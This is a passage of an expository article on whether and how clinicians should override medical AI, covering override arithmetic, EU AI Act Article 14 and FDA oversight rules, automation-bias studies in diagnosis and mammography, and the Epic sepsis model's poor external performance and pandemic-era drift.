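| AI alone | After override, if $r$ = 5% | Highest $r$ at which override does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 92.75% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 94.55% | 0.5% |

The break-even point is $a = w/(w+r)$, which is about 91% for these clinicians.

This sum treats all errors as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. In the example, override would still be worthwhile if each corrected error prevented more than 1.9 times the harm that each mistaken reversal caused. When the German radiologists questioned "normal" tags, they made about 400 mistaken referrals for every cancer they found. The referrals may well have been worthwhile despite that ratio, because a second look by colleagues does far less harm than a missed cancer.

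A hospital that demands a written reason for every rejection, as in the thyroid case, will discourage some overrides, and the formula shows how this affects accuracy. If the requirement cuts $r$ from 5% to 2% and $w$ only from 50% to 45%, accuracy rises to 95.35%, slightly better than the AI alone. If $w$ instead falls to 20%, accuracy is 94.1%, and the hospital would do better to let the AI's results stand. A hospital can't know which has happened unless it later checks whether the AI or the clinician was right.

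### The case against override, and the replies

If AI keeps improving and clinicians do not, their overrides will eventually do more harm than good. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* took this view. Its authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Medical Economics reports their claim that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also outperforms the two together, so clinicians who correct it will probably make its results worse. They also expect doctors to lose skill as they come to rely on AI, which would lower $w$ further.

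epocrates, a medical reference service, gives some of the essay's figures. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians managed 15.9% on a subset of them. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Much of the evidence comes from models that are now outdated, so current systems are probably further ahead.

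However, these figures compare AI alone with doctors alone, and diagnosing well unaided is a different skill from spotting the AI's errors. Evidence on doctors and AI working together is mixed. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), recent results contradict the old rule that a human with a computer outperforms either alone. But *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a study in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. The argument against override is convincing when doctors second-guess every output of a highly accurate system, because almost no one could keep $r$ below half a percent. It is weaker when doctors have a particular reason to intervene.

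One such reason is that the patient is unusual. Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that diagnostic models perform reliably on common presentations and fail on rare ones. For example, software for reading bone X-rays that was trained on patients of all ages may raise many false alarms on children's wrists, because growing bones look different. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate overall but only 70% accurate for the 5% of patients who are unusual. If the clinicians from the earlier example override it only for those patients, accuracy in that group rises to 81.5% and overall accuracy to about 95.6%. If they override it for everyone, overall accuracy drops to 92.75%, as before. The gain depends on recognising unusual patients, and Toma and Yusupov suggest secondary software that would flag patients who differ from the training population.

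A related proposal is to divide cases by confidence. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a keynote by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team had found that AI help did not improve the accuracy of 227 radiologists on average. Rajpurkar proposed that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This would prevent many mistaken reversals, but nobody would be left to catch the AI's confident errors, such as a high cancer score based on a false smoking entry.

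That kind of error supports another reply: the clinician may know something the system doesn't. If the record wrongly lists a patient as a smoker, a doctor who knows he has never smoked can correct that input. Her override can therefore be reliable even if the software reads scans far better than she does. This advantage will shrink as systems gain access to more information, and Microsoft's MAI-DxO already chooses what to ask the patient.

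Patients' values give clinicians a reason to intervene even when the AI is right about the disease. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* holds that clinicians need the authority to set aside a recommendation that conflicts with the patient's values or circumstances. For example, a frail 88-year-old with a suspicious lung nodule may prefer living with the uncertainty to having a biopsy. His doctor can cancel the recommended biopsy without disputing the estimated risk. This is a good argument for human control over what to do about a diagnosis, but it doesn't justify changing the diagnosis itself, since the patient's wishes have no bearing on whether the nodule is cancer.

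The remaining reply is that someone must answer for the result. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician who cannot decline an AI recommendation cannot sensibly be accountable for its consequences. *Don't blame me* (2026) similarly found in an experiment that people overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash when they had no meaningful choice. So a hospital that holds doctors responsible should give them real power to override. But a hospital or developer could instead take responsibility for a system whose results no doctor may change.

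### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law does not leave override to the arithmetic. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

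- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The power to disregard or reverse an output covers authority and, at least formally, effect. Understanding and interpretation cover part of the necessary skill. The list does not mention time or access to information from outside the system. Even if a developer supplied a stop button, a warning about automation bias and a clear explanation of the score, the radiologist could still have 12 seconds per scan. A court might read a time requirement into the word "effectively".

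Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. It has no such rule for a cancer diagnosis. Hospitals must assign the overseers, and Dennstädt and colleagues recommend that hospitals use structured override protocols and give overseers the authority and technical means to adapt a system or switch it off.

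Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that the high-risk rules cover AI medical devices if device law requires an outside body to assess them, as it does for the vast majority. The rules were due to apply to these devices from August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postpones them until 2 August 2028. Industry associations wanted device law alone to govern these products, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction, but the proposal was dropped in negotiations. The regulation keeps medical devices under the Act and lets the Commission limit particular requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

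The amendment leaves a large gap for older products. A system already on the market by August 2028 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged mammography system for years without Article 14 ever applying to it. The rules may change again before they take effect, because a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical devices and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.

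### The FDA's independent-review test

In the US, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Congress decided in 2016 that some decision-support software is not a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency draws the line. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the version of 29 January. The guidance is non-binding. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four of these criteria:

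1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

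Software that fails a criterion is still legal to sell, but it remains a device under FDA oversight. All software that analyzes scans fails the first criterion, even if its output is easy to check.

For independent review, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the intended patients, the inputs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and what is known or missing for the individual patient. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and doctors have enough time and training to assess its suggestions. They still can't review those suggestions independently, because they can't see which inputs the program used, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or which variables mattered most. This standard is close to the second condition for a real override, but the FDA asks whether the doctor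 can follow the software's reasoning, and a doctor could do that without having any information that the software lacks.

The FDA has become more lenient about software that gives a single answer. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* explains that under the agency's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid enforcement. A single specific answer still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now intends not to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one particular antibiotic, or name one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But the doctor may have no evidence beyond the software's output that the alternatives are improbable. A list of three diagnoses with reasons would at least let her compare them.

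The FDA does not extend this leniency to time-critical software. It reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that this pressure increases automation bias. Sepsis alarms therefore remain devices. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from information such as blood pressure and smoking history can avoid enforcement, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical", so developers have to guess how it treats predictions between a day and a decade ahead. Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That criticism of the citation is fair, but the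 FDA's point still holds because lack of time alone can prevent a doctor from checking a recommendation.

The guidance covers the decision the developer intends the software to be used for, but not how busy a particular hospital is. A program that suggests diagnoses for long-standing joint pain could pass because its developer expects doctors to have time to read the evidence. A clinic could then book 20 patients an hour, leaving three minutes for each.

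## How well clinicians catch wrong AI advice

Overrides improve results only if clinicians correct enough wrong outputs without reversing too many right ones. Early figures for both rates are not encouraging. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six right ones. At those rates, overrides would lower the accuracy of any system that was right more than about 75% of the time. Figures from real use are rarer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, cite one deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical record.

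### Sound and flawed advice from a chatbot

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half the physicians got the chatbot's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

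In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received unaltered LLM advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

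These averages include the three cases in which everyone had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, physicians given flawed advice got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. So they probably resisted most of the bad advice, but they were wrong about four times as often as colleagues given sound advice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of bad information, not specifically automation bias. Every physician in the trial had AI advice available, so it compared good advice with bad. A doctor would also do worse with a misprinted textbook than with a correct one, and that would not be automation bias. To isolate automation bias, researchers would need to know how physicians do on the same cases without advice, and whether they would trust the same wrong advice less if it came from a person.

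Other experiments have made both comparisons, and the results mostly support the reply. Sánchez describes one in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who could see a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), compared with 19 of 47 (40.4%) for physicians who could not see it. Physicians and the AI apparently made the same mistake independently in many of these cases, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

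The right remedy depends on why doctors accept wrong AI advice. Warning them about machines would help if they trust machines too much, but if they are bad at checking plausible advice from any source, they need some way to check it.

### Learning from experience that the AI is wrong

A clinician who can't see the error in one case might still notice a pattern after many patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

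The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of the drug, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 50 for both groups. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
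|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients with the unfavourable label. In the second, they came to believe that an ineffective drug worked. Following the labels also made the error harder to see. A typical physician in the second experiment treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw most of them recover, which left only six or seven untreated patients for comparison. Vinas and colleagues also measured attitudes to AI in the first experiment and found that physicians with favourable views followed the labels no more than sceptics did.

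The physicians' trust may have been partly reasonable. They knew nothing else about the disease, nobody told them that the AI was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The same pattern appeared in an earlier version of the experiment with members of the public and non-AI labels, so labels in general seem to have this effect. But these physicians saw a clear outcome within seconds for every patient, which almost never happens on a ward, and most still didn't notice that the labels were useless. Hospitals therefore shouldn't expect staff to discover a faulty classification through ordinary experience.

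### Rejecting good advice

Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which a clinician gives AI advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI predictions did not reliably do so, even though they contained useful information.

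The researchers compared the probabilities that radiologists gave with those of an ideal reasoner. In simplified form,

$$\text{final odds} = \text{radiologist's own odds} \times L^{b}$$

Here $L$ is the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely its score would be if the patient were ill than if the patient were healthy. The exponent $b$ is the weight the radiologist gives this evidence, and it should be 1 if the evidence is independent of her own. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of disease (odds of 1 to 4) and the AI's evidence has a strength of 12. With full weight, the odds become 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. With half that weight, the chance is about 46%. If she acts on anything above 50%, she would then dismiss a warning she should have accepted.

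Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement and treated the two as independent when they were not. If a radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction are both based on the same shadow, the prediction adds little evidence, and a radiologist who counts it in full becomes too confident. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should usually assign a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Rajpurkar, a co-author, applies similar reasoning in the proposal to divide cases by confidence.

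In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians were usually wrong when they rejected the AI's answer. They first diagnosed an image of the ear on their own and then saw the AI's diagnosis, which differed from theirs 499 times. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of those cases, and 95.9% of their final diagnoses were right. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, only 31.7% were right. Professors of otology rejected the AI's answer more often than trainees did, and were right 42.3% of the time when they did so, compared with about 17% for junior residents. The AI improved accuracy overall, as clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing its answer and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses.

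The same clinicians can therefore accept too much wrong advice and reject too much right advice. Making them more sceptical of all advice would reduce the first error but increase the second. A useful remedy has to help them tell right advice from wrong, and a trial that tests it only on wrong advice can't show whether it does.

### Breast screening

Laboratory studies of mammography have produced some of the largest effects. In one that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results are open to the same objection as the Pakistan trial's,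 since they compare right suggestions with wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real screening software.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English breast screening programme assessed 60 cases unaided while cameras tracked their eyes, then read the same cases with commercial AI software six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the software failed to mark. Readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, or from about ten of the 14 to five or six. The difficulty of the cases cannot explain the fall, because the same readers had found many of these cancers unaided. Readers also shifted their gaze slightly less often on the images where the software had missed a cancer.

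False alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy cases that the software had marked as suspicious, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whom six of the ten readers would have recalled unaided. Only two would have recalled her after seeing three AI marks on her images, the highest with a suspicion score of 35%. Perhaps the modest scores reassured them. Readers can examine a false mark and reject it, but they have nothing to check when the software leaves a cancer unmarked. The researchers therefore advise developers to set thresholds that minimise missed cancers, without adding so many marks that reading slows down. The test was small and had far more AI errors than normal screening, so the 32-point drop does not predict what happens in a clinic.

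In the German screening study, known as PRAIM, the software's label changed how radiologists worked. Eisemann and colleagues measured a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations labelled "normal", 30 seconds for those without a label and 99 seconds for those labelled highly suspicious. Some radiologists read all their "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. The other software could not show the safety-net alerts, so these radiologists did not see them on the examinations most likely to need one.

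The "normal" tags may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations, or 13 per 100,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists read without the AI viewer, they found 25 among the 107,164 examinations that the software had rated normal, or 23 per 100,000. The numbers are small and radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so the tags may not have caused the difference. If they caused all of it, they led radiologists to miss cancer in about 16 women in the AI group, compared with up to 204 cancers that the alerts helped to find.

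Eisemann and colleagues argue that holding the alerts back until the radiologist has read the images limits automation bias, and radiologists did reject slightly more than half of the alerts. After a further check at the consensus conference, only about half of the accepted alerts led to a recall. Of the women recalled this way, 38% had cancer, about twice the share among recalled women generally. But nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because some of those women may have had cancers that will appear during the two to three years of follow-up. Until then, the rejections aren't evidence of good judgement.

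The Swedish MASAI trial has followed women long enough to count missed cancers. Only examinations with the top AI score of 10 went to two radiologists, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without.

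RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, reported this as a 12% lower chance of a cancer diagnosis after screening. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial does show that AI support was not substantially worse, and fewer interval cancers were invasive with AI support than without it (75 against 89).

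AI can improve cancer screening overall even if automation bias causes some missed cancers. For example, if software marks 90 of every 100 cancers and the marks raise detection of those from 75% to 85%, radiologists find nine more cancers. If detection of the other ten falls by 32 points, as in the eye-tracking study, they miss about three more. An earlier eye-tracking study, announced by RSNA (2025), found that AI helped radiologists give more of their attention to suspicious areas and improved detection. The gains and losses may well come from the same shift of attention, but they affect different women.

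### Explanations

Regulators have encouraged developers to attach explanations to AI outputs so that clinicians can spot errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea with hospital clinicians in 13 US states and published the results in *JAMA* in 2023. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that unaided clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure correctly in 73% of cases. Accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding image-based explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients.

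Written explanations from language models might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone. The single diagnosis raised it by 5 points and the list by 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance.

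It is less clear that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% when it gave a list and only its first choice counted, so radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning had better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three forms were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and a single diagnosis 30.6% of the time.

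Doctors shown a list of options with reasons followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time. This counts against the idea that seeing several options makes doctors compare them. The reasons may make it look as if the options have already been compared. There were few cases with wrong advice, and they differed between groups, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentages.

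### Changing when and how clinicians see the advice

A simple remedy is to ask for the clinician's own opinion first, so that the AI's answer doesn't shape her first look at the case. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this order with the reverse, using 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first. In both groups the system then produced a table that compared the physician's diagnoses with the AI's, marked disagreements and criticised each diagnosis.

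Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The overall difference between the two orders could be chance, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, and its advice contained no planted errors, so physicians gained by following it. The results therefore don't show that seeing the AI first is safer, and it may be the worse order when the system fails.

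The critique of the physician's reasoning may explain why this system helped when plain access to GPT-4 had barely helped in the earlier trial, which used the same cases. But the customised system included other changes too, and no group received the critique alone. The system also misled some physicians. When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

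Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's opinion wasn't fully independent of the physician's. In a sample of cases where the physician had answered first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly counting her own opinion twice, much like the radiologists in Agarwal's experiments. Developers could avoid this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

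Confidence cues show clinicians which advice to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), the team behind the Pakistan trial, tested these cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice in three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on benchmarks, along with a rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

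That is about half the size of the loss in the first trial, a good result for an intervention as simple as a coloured light. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the researchers planted these errors and other language models had a fair chance of detecting them. When a model makes an unplanted mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one. The physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and might check it less carefully than she would with no light.

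Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, varied what physicians read about responsibility. They randomised 105 licensed physicians and analysed 96 after excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise the diagnosis. A control group read nothing about responsibility. Others read that the physician was fully responsible, or that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. In the "dynamic" version, reminders of accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

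| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 4 points |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference, which is a concern for anyone who relies on liability to keep doctors alert. Equal responsibility made them much too confident and may have lowered their accuracy, although that drop could be chance. The equal and dynamic groups started with similar accuracy and changed their diagnoses about equally often, so the dynamic group seems to have been better at choosing when to change.

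A gain of 12.5 points from a reminder is surprisingly large, and the study needs repeating because each group had only 24 physicians. Liu and Wu warn that the reminders could lose their effect as physicians tire of them. All four groups gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but their results ranged from 50% to 72%, so forming a first opinion is evidently not enough by itself.

### Training and loss of skill

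Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to adopt, but it has the least evidence behind it. Bad advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had taken a 20-hour course. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped, if at all. Medical experience gives partial protection. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists coped with wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

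Even experienced clinicians may lose some of their skill when they use AI routinely. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, which compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it for routine use. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 1,443 procedures in the three months before and the three months after the change. It had no control group, so different patients or seasonal variation could explain some of the fall. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

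If the loss is real, it matters most when the software is off or misses something. AI raised adenoma detection by about 14 points in the randomised trial, so a doctor who has lost six points of unaided skill may still find more with the software than she did before. But her ability to notice what it misses would decline, and the override would protect patients less each year even if nobody changed the rules. Sánchez suggests that hospitals regularly test clinicians without AI, although nobody knows how often to test or how large a drop should cause concern. A viewer that makes radiologists read each image before any alert appears might also keep them in practice.

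### Corrections that lead to new errors

In most of these experiments, the AI advises on each case only once. A system that advises on a patient throughout a hospital stay will keep making recommendations after a clinician corrects it. Chen and colleagues examined what happens after a correction by feeding 300 cases to AI systems step by step, with only the information available at each point, and stopping at the first serious error. They then continued from there with different kinds of feedback. Reviewers with clinical training judged the results for 150 of these errors.

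A bare instruction to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors, while a correction that named the problem, the right action and the reason resolved 73.6%. However, 30.2% of the detailed corrections were followed within two steps by a new, unrelated problem that could harm the patient, compared with 19.7% of the bare instructions. Only 39.6% of the detailed corrections led to a safe recovery with no new problem.

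The corrections were rarely faulty, but Chen and colleagues suspect that they went out of date. For example, a doctor might tell the system to withhold a blood thinner until a scan has ruled out bleeding. The scan comes back clear the next day, but the system still advises against the drug. Consistent with this explanation, claims unsupported by the newest evidence made up 21% of the new problems after detailed corrections and 13% after bare rejections.

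The researchers supplied these corrections to AI systems in replayed cases, so the results don't show how often a clinician's override harms a real patient. Ten reviewers who rated the harm from the same 50 errors also agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Still, detailed corrections led to an acceptable next decision 56% of the time, compared with 15% for bare rejections. A clinician who overrules such a system should therefore give her reasons, and check its advice again when new test results arrive.

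## Correcting or stopping a system used in many hospitals

Because an override leaves the software unchanged, similar patients can get the same wrong result at every hospital that runs the same version.

Doctors' errors vary more than those of shared software. A patient who takes her scan to a second hospital has a fair chance of seeing a doctor who wouldn't make the same mistake as the first. If both hospitals rely on the same software, the second opinion may repeat the first one's error. A software fault can also cause many errors overall but few at each hospital. If a fault in a sepsis alert caused one extra missed case a month at each of 700 hospitals, staff at any one hospital would see 12 a year and could put them down to bad luck, but the yearly total would be 8,400.

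Individual clinicians see too few cases to notice even a large difference in quality. If one system's alerts are right 12% of the time and another's are right 25% of the time, a nurse who gets ten alerts has about a two-thirds chance of seeing no more than one true alarm with the worse system, and about a one-in-four chance with the better one. She also gets no alert for the patients that either system misses.

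Tests at other hospitals are an unreliable guide too. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on outside data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in area under the curve (AUC), a large drop given that guessing scores 0.5. Patients, scanners and imaging protocols vary between hospitals, and a model may have learned to rely on marks that one type of scanner leaves on images.

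### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems sells the leading health record software in US hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside that software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Healthcare Innovation reported that the encounters came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

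The first version is a logistic regression. It multiplies facts from the patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medication, by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. It recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a score reaches the hospital's threshold.

Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. With an alert threshold of 6, the counts were as follows:

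| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Even the correct alerts often gave doctors no new information. Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

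Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, far above the researchers' 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it didn't use the definition of sepsis that matters to patients. A model that predicts when doctors will recognise sepsis can score well but be of little use to them.

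Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the interruptions but raised the share of missed cases above 67%. With an AUC of 0.63, no threshold could have fixed both problems.

Other hospitals got different results from the same model. Its AUC in independent tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good alert would be most valuable at these hospitals.

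### How the pandemic changed the alerts

Drift is a change in a system's performance after launch. It can happen even if nobody changes the model, because patients and treatments change and hospitals replace equipment or recode their data.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared alerts from the Epic model in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

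In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained about the number of them. The hospital responded quickly to a problem that staff could see, but the model may not have become any worse at spotting sepsis. The researchers did not measure its accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, which left a sicker group of patients on the wards. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

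The nurses could complain only about alerts they received, not about cases the model missed. The 2021 results did not end the model's use. Michigan resumed using the original version for live alerts at some point after the pause and did not replace it until late 2024.

### Version 2

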